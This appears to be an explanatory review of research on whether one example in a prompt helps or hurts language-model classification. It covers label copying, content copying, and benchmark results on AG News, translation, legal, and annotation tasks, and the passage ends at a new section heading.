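# When a single example in the prompt makes a language model worse at classification

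## What a single example can teach a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. People use these models for classification, which means putting each item into one of a few fixed categories, for example sorting news articles by subject or comments into abusive and harmless. The user describes the task in ordinary language in a text called the prompt, which often includes one sample item with its correct answer. In many tests, including this example has made the model's answers worse, although people generally expect it to help.

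### How a prompt becomes a classifier

A classification prompt has up to three parts. The instruction states the task and lists the allowed answers, called labels. An optional example shows an input with its correct label. The final part is the new input, followed by a cue after which the model continues the text. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) uses this layout to sort news articles. Its instruction names four categories (World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology) and asks for only the category name. Each example is an article with its category filled in, and the new article ends with an empty category line. Removing the example doesn't change the instruction or the new article.

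Researchers then have to get a label from the model. Dwivedi and Soni let the model write up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), then use a parser, a small program that searches the output for a valid category name. If the parser finds none, the result is a parse failure and counts as an error, even if the model's judgement was right. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, avoid parse failures by computing how probable the model makes each allowed label as the next piece of text and taking the most probable one. Their prompts isolate the effect of the examples less well, because the prompts with examples also reword the question and place it later.

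The names for these prompts come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples in few-shot prompts, but later classification tests more often use 2 to 10. Brown and colleagues gave the one-shot prompt its own name because it resembles the way people explain tasks to each other. For example, people hiring workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, commonly show them one demonstration.

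Papers also call an example a demonstration, an exemplar or a shot, and some use "one-shot" for one example per class. For instance, the one-shot prompt in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) has a positive and a negative example for every verb pattern tested. Such a prompt shows both classes, so its results do not apply to a prompt with a single example.

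The effect of an example also depends on the kind of model. Developers first train a base model only to continue text. They usually then train it further to follow written requests, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants. Much of the early research on examples used base models, often with no instruction in the prompt.

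### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of inputs that receive the correct label. It can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 10 of 100 messages are urgent and a model labels all 100 "not urgent", its accuracy is 0.90, even though it identified none of the urgent messages.

Macro F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. The F1 of the class combines them:

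F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The model that never outputs "urgent" has an F1 of 0 on the urgent class and about 0.95 on the other, so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

### Four things an example conveys

An example in a prompt carries four kinds of information:

- the output format, such as a bare category name after a colon
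- the set of labels, or at least one member of it
- the kind of input to expect: its topic, length and style
- the link between input and label, which is the part that illustrates the rule

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proposed this division, then corrupted each part in turn to see which ones the models' performance depended on. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt.

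In one study, replacing each example's label with a random choice from the allowed labels, which broke the link between input and label, lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 on average in classification. Other parts of the examples mattered more. Swapping the inputs for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Swapping the labels for random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the examples contained only inputs or only labels, instead of pairs, the model did about as well as with no examples, or worse.

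Min and colleagues concluded that the models mostly relied on links between inputs and labels that they had learned in training, and used the examples to identify the task. A single review labelled "positive" or "negative" is enough for a model to recognize the task as sentiment analysis, even if the label is wrong. A model's prior is the answer it would give, or the task it would assume, before it sees any example.

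Min and colleagues' finding is now mainly of historical interest, and it is an average. On one dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied that correct labels can matter much more than the averages suggest, depending on the set-up. Min and colleagues did not test prompts with just one example. They also did not test instruction-following models, though they expected them to behave the same way.

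Min and colleagues used bare templates by default, unlike present practice, so the examples had to convey everything about the task. In a prompt like Dwivedi and Soni's, the instruction specifies the format and lists every label, and a user who writes out the classification rule also supplies the link between inputs and labels. The example then adds little beyond a sample of the input, but anything unrepresentative about it is still in the prompt.

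### Why one example is a special case

A prompt with one example shows the model only one class, whereas 16 examples drawn at random from two equally common classes have just a 1 in 32,768 chance of all carrying the same label. Liu (2026) found in *In-Context Fixation* that when eight examples all carried one label, six base models correctly classified at most 12% of inputs from the other class. That experiment didn't test prompts with a single example, and chat models may well react less strongly, but the reassuring result on random labels can't be assumed to hold when only one label appears in the prompt.

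A single example also fits many rules. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) designed a message-sorting task in which the rules that fit an example are easy to count. Each message has six yes-or-no properties, such as whether it concerns travel, requests a payment or has a deadline within a day. Each rule specifies two properties and whether each must be present or absent. Messages that meet both requirements go into folder A, and all others go into folder B. There are 15 pairs of properties and four ways to set each pair, which makes 60 rules.

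Any given message meets exactly one of the four settings for each pair. One message that goes into A therefore leaves 15 of the 60 rules standing, and one that goes into B leaves 45. A well-chosen second message does a good deal more. If it matches the A message in five of the six properties and yet goes into B, only 5 rules remain, because the rule must involve the one property that changed. Words can do more still. The most specific note in the experiment names one requirement and the other relevant property, which leaves 2 rules before the model sees any sorted message, and a single A message then settles the matter. (These counts follow from the design. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models with even numbers of sorted messages, never with one.)

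Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, call examples that fit several plausible rules ambiguous, and examples that fit only one identifying. Adding examples does not remove an ambiguity that they all share. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 examples in which two rules predicted every label equally well. In one prompt, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on inputs where the two rules give different labels, such as a positive restaurant review, to see which rule it used. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment. The examples supported both rules equally, so this preference must have come from the model's prior.

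An instruction can break such a tie, at least in a model that has learned to follow instructions. Si and colleagues added a sentence naming the less usual rule (topic, length, punctuation and so on). Averaged over their datasets, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 followed that rule 30.5% of the time without the instruction and 54.7% with it. The base version went from 46.9% to 44.5%, so the instruction didn't help. Even when the rule was plainly stated, other influences still affected the instruction-tuned model's answers.

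### The urgent-message case

The same method of testing where the candidate rules disagree also works for a prompt with a stated rule and one example. Suppose the instruction is "A message is urgent if it asks for action within 24 hours." The example is a traveller's message, "I missed my connection, please rebook me tonight," labelled "urgent". It correctly illustrates the rule, but a model could also pick up on its travel topic or its label.

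A model could respond to this prompt in three ways. Rule use means answering each new message by the stated criterion. Content copying means letting the example's topic, wording or surface details decide, so that travel messages come out urgent and others do not. Label copying means giving the example's answer too often, whatever the new message contains; the research literature calls this majority-label bias. In their pure forms the three give different answers to three short messages:

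| New message | Rule use | Content copying | Label copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A traveller asks for hotel tips for a trip next spring | no | yes | yes |
| A supplier asks for payment of an invoice due today | yes | no | yes |
| A customer sends a thank-you note | no | no | yes |
| Correct answers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Macro F1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Content copying and label copying need different remedies. An example on another topic might fix the first, and an example from the other class might fix the second. In both cases the model classifies one message in three correctly, so accuracy does not distinguish them, and neither does macro F1. A user has to check the individual answers to tell which fault the model has.

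The choice of test messages can completely hide the fault. If every new message came from a traveller who needs something tonight, all three ways of answering would score 100%. The choice of example also affects the score. If the example were a thank-you note labelled "not urgent" instead of the stranded traveller's message, a model that copies the label would answer "not urgent" all three times and get two messages right, despite having the same fault.

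Interpreting the answers also requires the zero-shot results for the same messages. A model may call the hotel question urgent even without an example, perhaps because it associates travel with haste, and then its "yes" is no evidence of copying. Three messages are also too few to show whether a real model copies, since it may follow the rule on some inputs and copy on others. A proper test needs many messages of each kind and several example draws, meaning different choices of the example from the available pool.

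Karakaş and Şimşek report a real case in which two models with similar accuracy made different errors. The task was to classify Turkish sentences by whether they used a verb idiomatically, as in "give inspiration" for "inspire", or literally, as in "give a pen". With one example per class for each verb pattern, the two models reached overall accuracies of 0.823 and 0.816. GPT-OSS-20B found 84% of the idiomatic sentences but wrongly labeled about a quarter of the literal sentences with the same verbs as idiomatic. Qwen 2.5 14B made no errors on those literal sentences but missed half of the idiomatic ones.

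### Two claims to test

Testing the claim that a single example often hurts requires comparing two prompts that differ only in the example, on the same inputs and with the same model. Even a correct example can hurt. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates an example's correctness from its utility, which it defines as the error rate without the example minus the error rate with it. A correct example is harmful if its utility is negative. In Dwivedi and Soni's news test, one example lowered macro F1 in three of five models. *MELABenchv1* (2025), a set of tests in Maltese, reports that one example gave mixed results in classification, with slight losses on some tasks, but consistent gains where the model has to write text.

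In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), 12 of 21 combinations of model and task got worse with examples. One proposed explanation is that models rely on legal phrases in the examples instead of the rule, which would be content copying. This is a hypothesis, and label copying could produce a drop of the same size, so the lower score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

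The other claim is that small models copy the example, while large models learn the rule behind it and apply that rule to inputs that look nothing like the example. The evidence on model size conflicts. Qiu and colleagues found that correct but altered examples were more harmful in smaller models. But in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that deliberately wrong labels reduced the performance of the large models in many families and didn't change that of the small ones.

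## Benchmark tests that add examples one at a time

Since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers have scored models on the same inputs with no examples, then one, then several. Adding one example lowers the score for some models and raises it for others. The most striking recent figures come from a study with serious flaws.

### GPT-3 in 2020

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot scores on dozens of tasks for eight base models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. More examples usually helped. But on LAMBADA, a test where the model must supply the last word of a passage, one example lowered accuracy at all eight sizes. GPT-3 fell from 76.2% to 72.5%, and the smallest model from 42.7% to 22.0%. The other six lost between 3.5 and 7.8 percentage points.

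Most of the larger models recovered when they got more examples. With 15 examples, GPT-3 reached 86.4%, and every model with at least 2.7 billion parameters scored 9 to 11 points higher than with none. The smallest model stayed at 22.0%.

The LAMBADA comparison, however, changes the prompt format as well as the number of examples. Only the prompts with examples turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank question, with a line for the missing word and an arrow before the answer. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models needed several examples to recognize this pattern. If so, the drop came from an unfamiliar format that one example was not enough to explain, rather than from the example itself. A zero-shot prompt in the same format would have settled the question.

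GPT-3 also did worse with one example than with none on several other tasks. Its score fell from 78.9% to 78.1% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a story, and from 58.4% to 57.4% on a set of school reading tests. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, it fell from 91% to 87%, a difference of four answers on a test with only 100 questions.

One example mostly helped GPT-3 on tasks closer to classification, though later experiments on labels found a drop on DBpedia, a topic dataset. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, rose from 60.5% to 76.7%. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 70.4%, but four of the seven smaller models got worse. Those four results mean little, because guessing gives about 50% on RTE and Brown and colleagues considered only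 the largest model convincingly better than chance.

One of the largest gains was on WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. All eight models scored 0% without an example and about 50% with one. Guessing would also give about 50%, so the zeros must reflect a problem with how the test obtained or scored the answers. The example fixed that problem, but the models still couldn't do the task. A higher score after one example therefore doesn't show that the model has learned a rule from it.

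### An example that leaked into a translation

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, found a drop that is harder to blame on the format. They had two smaller versions of GPT-3, called Babbage and Curie, translate French into English. Their plainest prompt was the word "French", a colon and the French phrase, followed on the next line by "English" and another colon. They also tried to reproduce the results in the GPT-3 paper with its original prompts. The scores are in BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one:

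| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colon prompt | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain colon prompt | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain colon prompt | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Prompts from the GPT-3 paper | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Prompts from the GPT-3 paper | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Prompts from the GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |

One example lowered the score by more than 5 points with the plain prompt and raised it by more than 5 points with the original prompts. The plain prompt gives the cleaner comparison because adding the example doesn't change its format. The original zero-shot prompt asked a question ("What is the English translation of…"), while the original prompts with examples put an equals sign between the two languages. Part of the gain from the first example with the original prompts therefore came from dropping a poor question format.

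Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and concluded that the meaning of the example had leaked into the translations. The models treated the example and the new phrase as parts of one continuous story. They called this "semantic contamination" and reported seeing it on a variety of other tasks with few examples. In the terms used here, it is content copying and can't be label copying, because a translation has no fixed set of labels.

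Ten examples reversed the drop in scores, but the models did barely better than with none. A zero-shot prompt that introduced a "masterful French translator" did about as well as ten examples, scoring 26.5 with Babbage and 32.9 with Curie. Reynolds and McDonell took this as evidence that examples mainly help a model identify a task it has already learned, and that a good description can do the same.

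This is good evidence that content from a single example can leak into the output, at least in a base model, but it is weaker evidence about current chat models. The plain prompt contained no instruction, so the models had no indication that the two phrases were unrelated. The explanation is also based on reading the outputs rather than counting how many contained leaked content.

### Five chat models on 200 news articles

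The study by Dwivedi and Soni, from July 2026, is closer to present practice. They tested five instruction-tuned models on 200 articles from AG News, a standard dataset of short news items, with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples. The models always chose their most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. The scores are macro F1:

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Change from 0 to 1 |
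|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 | +0.011 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 | −0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 | +0.340 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 | −0.182 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 | −0.150 |

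Of the three losses after one example, GPT-4o-mini's is small enough to be noise. Its one-shot score falls well within the 95% confidence interval for its zero-shot score, 0.797 to 0.888. For Llama 4 Scout the intervals are far apart, at 0.829 to 0.921 without an example and 0.633 to 0.754 with one. Dwivedi and Soni give no interval for Llama 3.3 70B with one example, but its drop is nearly as large, and they found its scores with two, five and eight examples all significantly below its zero-shot score. Overall, they found two large drops, one large gain and two changes that could be noise.

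The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the large gain. Dwivedi and Soni think it could already sort the articles but didn't answer in a usable form until it had seen an example. If so, this case is similar to WiC. They don't report how often its zero-shot answers failed to parse, so their figures can't confirm this explanation.

Neither of the two models that lost the most is the smallest of the five. Without examples they had two of the three highest scores, so their scores had further to fall. Dwivedi and Soni advise measuring a model's zero-shot score first, then avoiding examples if it is above 0.85 and adding one or two if it is below 0.70. The advice doesn't always hold, even in their own data. Gemini Flash Lite started at 0.886 and still scored slightly higher with every number of examples, although its best gain was not statistically significant.

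### Weaknesses of the news study

Each one-shot score is based on a single choice of example. Dwivedi and Soni took their examples from a fixed set, ordered them by class and did not repeat the test with different examples. They don't say which class the single example came from. Their confidence intervals account for variation in the test articles but not in the choice of example, and they acknowledge that their scores apply to one particular prompt.

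Dwivedi and Soni also seem to have selected articles separately for each number of examples. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.695 with one example, 0.820 with two and 0.704 with three. As they suggest, the particular examples may matter more here than their number.

The scoring of Llama 3.3 70B is a bigger concern. The first parser found no label in 19.5% of its zero-shot answers, 40% of its one-shot answers and 76% of its answers with five examples. With that parser, its one-shot score was 0.542. Dwivedi and Soni then wrote a second parser, which cut the failures to zero with up to three examples and to 2% with five or eight. The scores in the table above come from the second parser.

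They explain the failures with a typical answer, which describes the article and then ends "I would classify this as: World". But the first parser, as they print it, searches for a category name anywhere in the answer, ignoring capitalization, so it would have found "World". The answer also has at least 22 tokens before the label, and the models could write only 20, so the label would have been cut off and no parser could have found it.

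The two printed parsers also can't explain the failure rates. Apart from rare cases, the only answers that the second accepts and the first rejects are variant spellings of the Science/Technology label, such as "Science Technology". Of the 200 answers given with five examples in the prompt, the first parser rejected 148 that the second accepted. If all of those were variants of that one label, at least 97 would be wrong, since only 51 of the articles were about science and technology. The model would then have got no more than about half of the articles right, but its reported score is 0.785. Either the code that Dwivedi and Soni ran differs from the code they printed, or some of the reported numbers are wrong.

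This casts doubt on their claim that the remaining drop reflects the model's judgement. They reason that the second parser found a label in nearly every answer, so the errors must be real. But that parser takes the first category name it finds. If an answer began "This article discusses the business side of football" and broke off after 20 tokens, the parser would record "Business", whatever the model was about to conclude. Longer answers after an example could therefore lower the score without any change in judgement. (Someone who used the same parser in a working system would still get the wrong labels.)

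Some of the statistics are also implausible. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individual results. Dwivedi and Soni report a d of 1.70 for Gemini's gain from two examples, which they would class as very large, but they also report a p-value of 0.23, which means that chance could easily have produced the gain. With 200 articles in each condition, the two figures can't both be right. Dwivedi and Soni may have divided by the uncertainty of the overall score, which gives about 1.8, instead of by the spread among articles, which gives roughly 0.1. The same mistake would explain most of the d of 10.98 reported for Llama 3.1 8B. They also give that model's average F1 as 0.681, although its six scores average 0.748.

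This makes the exact size of the one-shot scores unreliable, though it doesn't prove them wrong. It also leaves the cause unclear. Label copying would show clearly in the scores for each class. If the single example was a World article and the model copied its label, the model would find nearly all World articles but would also put many others in that class, and recall for the other three classes would fall. Dwivedi and Soni report F1 for each class only as an average over all six example counts, so their results don't show whether this happened with one example.

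The overall scores are only weak evidence of label copying. Dwivedi and Soni balanced the classes where they could, so prompts with five or eight examples should have covered all four classes, while prompts with one, two or three could not. Llama 3.3 70B partly recovered at five and eight examples, as expected if it was copying labels. But it did worse with two examples than with one, and Llama 4 Scout did as badly with eight as with one.

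### Other results on the same news dataset

Other researchers' tests of similar models on AG News help show which of these scores are unusual. Llama 3.3 70B's strong zero-shot score is plausible. *CAPO* (2025), which presents a method for improving prompts automatically, reports that the same model reached 88.6% accuracy with a prompt that had an instruction and no examples. That was the best of a set of starting prompts, so a typical one would do somewhat worse.

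The low zero-shot score of Llama 3.1 8B looks less typical. In *FitCF* (2025), the earlier Llama 3 8B scored 72.4% on AG News without examples, and fewer than 1% of its answers fell outside the allowed labels. The model and prompt were slightly different, but the gap of about 20 points suggests that something in Dwivedi and Soni's set-up worked badly for the small model. Much of its large gain from one example may therefore come from overcoming that problem.

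*Bridging Zero-Shot and Fine-Tuned Performance in Text Classification through Retrieval-Augmented Prompting* (Khrapunova, 2025) provides the most important check, because it tests Llama 3.3 70B with examples. For each article to be classified, Khrapunova put the ten most similar of 10,000 labelled articles in the prompt, with no more than five from any class. Accuracy rose in all three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3), from 84–85% without examples to 88–90% in the best arrangement. Dwivedi and Soni described a "permanent performance depression" in Llama 3.3 70B whenever the prompt contained examples. Khrapunova's result rules that out as a general description of the model, though it doesn't show what one fixed example would do.

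*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports scores with a single example on AG News of 0.83 for a GPT model, 0.84 for a Llama model and 0.85 for a Qwen model. With ten examples, all three scored 0.88 or 0.89. The one-example scores are higher than the 0.757 and 0.695 of Dwivedi and Soni's two worst-affected models, but the example must have changed from article to article and usually had the same label as the article being classified. The same test included nearest neighbours, a simple method that just repeats the example's label when given only one, and it also scored 0.85. With a fixed example, this method would be right only about a quarter of the time on four equally common classes.

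A model that only copied the example's label would have scored 0.85 in that test, so the result can't show whether the language models used the rule or copied the answer. The comparison has no zero-shot scores to help settle this. It does show how much the choice of example matters. Copying the label usually gives the right answer when a system picks an example that closely resembles each new input, but when a user writes one fixed example into a prompt, copying its label gives the wrong answer for every input from another class.

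Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the dip in Llama 3.3 70B occurs because a few examples lead the model to reason about them instead of naming the category, and that more examples bring it back to short answers. They didn't test this, and an answer of 20 tokens leaves little room for reasoning. Khrapunova tested a version of the idea by adding written reasoning to each example, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 points across two datasets. On AG News, the reasoning changed 4.6% of GPT-4o's answers, turning right answers wrong in 2.7% of cases and wrong answers right in 1.6%. For instance, GPT-4o labeled an article about a software company's reorganization "business" and gave a sensible justification, but the dataset had it under technology. So reasoning can hurt accuracy on this task, but the effect is far smaller than a drop of 15 points.

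### A few examples on other tasks

On datasets other than AG News, one example sometimes lowers accuracy slightly and sometimes raises it. *TransMode-LLM* (2026) tested how well language models predict how people would travel. One example lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 57.5% to 54.0% on a sample of 1,000, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Examples helped in most of the other cases, but that comparison favours them because it sets the zero-shot score against the best score from any number of examples between one and ten. Even if the scores varied only at random, the best of several would usually beat a single zero-shot score.

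The Maltese tests in *MELABenchv1* avoid this bias by comparing exactly one example with none. With one example, the average score across many models was slightly lower on three topic-classification tasks: Taxi1500, News Categories and MultiEURLEX (a set of European Union laws). On SIB-200, another topic-classification task, one example raised some models' scores above that of an older system trained specifically for the task. The averages combine base models with instruction-tuned ones, so a loss in one group could cancel out a gain in the other.

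*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) covers a wider range of model sizes but compares only three examples with none. Five Llama models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, classified sentences as arguing for a position, arguing against it or making no argument. In most cases the three examples did not improve the results, and in some they made them clearly worse. The study suggests that three sentences couldn't represent the wide range of arguments in the data. That is a reasonable guess, and a single example would represent even less of that range. But because the study didn't test one or two examples, it can't show whether the first example made the results worse or whether they worsened only after more were added.

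### Harm from too many examples

Some models get worse only after many examples, which is a different problem from a drop after the first and has a different remedy. In Reynolds and McDonell's translation test, the first example lowered performance and adding nine more restored it. In the news study, however, Llama 3.1 8B improved a great deal with one example, kept most of that gain with up to five, and fell almost back to its zero-shot score with eight.

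Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) studied this later decline in *The Few-shot Dilemma* and called it over-prompting. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on classifying software requirements, the statements of what a program must do. A functional requirement describes something the program does, such as sending a receipt, while a non-functional one describes a quality it must have, such as speed or security. The prompts included up to 160 examples, along with a role for the model, a description of the task, the list of classes and the required output format.

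They compared three ways of choosing the examples:

- random sampling
- semantic similarity, which uses a separate model to find examples close in meaning to the new requirement
- TF-IDF, which finds examples that share distinctive words with it

In all three cases they took examples from each class in turn, so that common classes wouldn't crowd out rare ones. Six of the seven models did best with TF-IDF, so choosing examples by shared vocabulary worked better on this task than choosing them by similar meaning. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did best with random examples.

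On PURE, the larger of two datasets, performance generally peaked at about 5 to 20 examples. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B then slowly declined, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

Tang and colleagues attribute the small model's decline to difficulty with long prompts. That fits its behaviour with many examples but doesn't easily explain why it weakened from the beginning, when the prompts were still short. They also suggest that a model may need about 8 billion parameters to use examples well. Their own results don't support a sharp threshold, since the 7-billion-parameter Mistral improved throughout on PURE. On the other dataset, PROMISE, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma reached an F1 of 0.93 with its best number of examples, the same as GPT-4o. (These F1 scores weight each class by its size, unlike macro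 F1.)

The errors of Llama 3.2 3B also show that a model's bias can easily be mistaken for copying a label from the prompt. With more than 20 examples, it either called every requirement functional or seemed to guess. Even with its best number of examples, it found 98% of the functional requirements in PROMISE but only 24% of the non-functional ones. The examples alternated between the two classes, so the prompt had no majority label to copy. To establish label copying, a test therefore has to show that the model's preference for one answer changes when the label of the example changes.

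The decline was steeper when the models had to choose among the 12 classes of PROMISE instead of two. The performance of Gemma and both Llama models fell sharply as the number of examples grew, and Llama 3.2 3B often gave several classes for one requirement. The two GPT models showed no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 examples.

Tang and colleagues then relabelled the dataset to match the current version of the international standard that defines the classes. All seven models peaked with fewer examples than before, and GPT-4o, which had done poorly with the old labels, scored highest at 90.5%. The researchers suggest that the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training. If so, the closer a model's prior is to the labels, the fewer examples it needs and the sooner extra ones start to hurt its performance.

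Examples that don't match the inputs can lower accuracy without raising it first. *LAMUS* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on sorting sentences from court decisions into six classes by their role in the legal argument. Accuracy fell from 67.2% with no examples to 53.9% with 100. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch, since the examples described general legal situations and the test sentences came from Texas criminal cases. The mismatch may well have contributed, but the requirements study found a decline even when every example was picked for its similarity to the input.

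Neither study discusses the effect of the first example separately. The requirements study probably understates the risk of writing a single example into a prompt, because its examples were balanced across the classes and two of its three methods selected them again for each input.

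## Annotation studies on real classification tasks

Researchers in fields such as medicine, law and survey research use language models to annotate data that people would otherwise have to label by hand. The categories often have technical definitions, and the researchers may have only a few labelled cases to use as examples. In some tests on such data, adding examples raised scores by a large amount, and in others it lowered them by 10 percentage points or more. Hardly any of these tests measured copying, so most claims about it are inferred from the scores.

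### Studies with exactly one example

*Evaluating Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models on Code Comprehension and Generation* (2023), an early comparison, tested ten instruction-tuned models on four programming tasks, first with no example and then with one. Not all of the tasks were classification. The example raised the score in 25 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Models that scored below 10% without the example always improved by a large margin, probably because the example showed them what kind of answer to give. The paper attributes the losses to the longer prompt, which it says sometimes distracts the model, rather than to copying.

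*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from examples, with one-example prompts doing much better than prompts with none. Going beyond a few examples added little or nothing. Large models did not consistently outperform small ones. Examples similar to the new article worked better than random ones, but this doesn't show that the models learned more from them, because a model can often get the right answer by copying the label of a similar text. The same was true in the AG News tests that chose examples by similarity.

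Models also did consistently better with one example than with none in *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025), where open-weight models labelled texts by sentiment and toxicity. These tests were a side comparison for AutoAnnotator, a system that coordinates several small models to label data. According to the paper, the example helps a model "calibrate its label distributions" and reduces misunderstandings of the task. The first effect is close to label copying. A single example carries only one label, so it could help a model that uses that label too rarely and harm one that already uses it often enough.

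Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, which tested eight models on Chinese insider-trading decisions. The models had to fill in a form with about 40 fields, such as the name of the stock, the date of the trade and the legal category of the insider. Only some of these fields involve classification. The instructions listed the fields, supplied an output template and told the model to leave a field empty if the decision didn't mention it.

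Yu and colleagues reported two scores. Completeness is the share of the fields in the reference answer that the model also filled in, and accuracy is the share of those fields that it got right. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much of the form the model completed correctly. All figures are percentages, without the example and then with it:

| Model | Completeness | Accuracy | Completed correctly (estimate) |
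|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 76.4 → 76.4 | 57.4 → 58.5 | 44 → 45 |
| GLM4-9B | 68.9 → 61.4 | 67.0 → 57.2 | 46 → 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7 → 73.1 | 77.4 → 75.1 | 54 → 55 |
| Cleverlaw | 78.4 → 64.8 | 61.8 → 55.7 | 48 → 36 |
| Lawyer-LLM | 70.1 → 83.8 | 57.5 → 58.9 | 40 → 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.7 → 80.1 | 61.7 → 57.8 | 47 → 46 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.5 → 75.5 | 65.7 → 63.9 | 47 → 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.2 → 77.6 | 70.7 → 71.7 | 50 → 56 |

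Accuracy fell in five of the eight models, but by the estimate in the last column, only GLM4-9B and Cleverlaw clearly got worse. Accuracy excludes the fields that a model left empty, so a model that fills in more fields can become less accurate while getting more of the form right. Each model ran once, with some randomness in its output, so the smallest changes mean little.

Both models that clearly got worse are small (Cleverlaw is built on a model with 8 billion parameters), but Llama3-8B is about the same size and did slightly better with the example. Yu and colleagues conclude that one example can't overcome the models' difficulty with complex legal language. They didn't measure content copying, though it would be easy to spot in this task, because the stock name or trading date from the example would turn up in the form for another case.

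In a separate test, Yu and colleagues had models write a full legal analysis of each case, and one example moderately improved the results. The Maltese tests in *MELABenchv1* show a similar contrast between writing and classification. *MELABenchv1* links the slight losses in topic classification to long inputs that had to be cut short. If so, the models did worse because they received less of the text, and copying may have played no part.

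### Three examples in argument classification

Losses varied a great deal with model size in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*. The prompt with examples contained one for each answer ("For", "Against" and "No argument"), always in that order and always on the same topic as the sentence to be classified. These are the average accuracies over eight topics, with 200 sentences per topic:

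| Model | No examples | Three examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.8% | 55.1% | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4% | 57.6% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 61.9% | −10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 75.1% | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% | 73.9% | −2.2 |

The average losses of the two largest models are small enough to be chance, but the 10-point loss of the 8-billion-parameter model is not. The smallest model's gain is not good evidence that it learned the task. About 56% of the sentences in the full dataset are not arguments, so a model that answered "No argument" every time would have done about as well. "No argument" was also the label of the last example in the prompt, and language models sometimes favour the label they saw most recently. The accuracy figures don't show whether the smallest model did this.

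The effect also varied by topic. Three examples lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 80.0% to 64.0% on the minimum wage but raised it from 73.5% to 78.2% on abortion. Each topic had its own three examples, so this difference could come from the topic or from the examples chosen. With only 200 sentences, the gain on abortion is small enough to be due to chance.

The paper attributes the losses to unrepresentative examples and proposes choosing new ones for each sentence, but it didn't test whether that would help. The losses can't be explained by a model favouring the most common label in the prompt, one simple form of label copying, because each of the three labels appeared once.

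### Large gains on specialist categories

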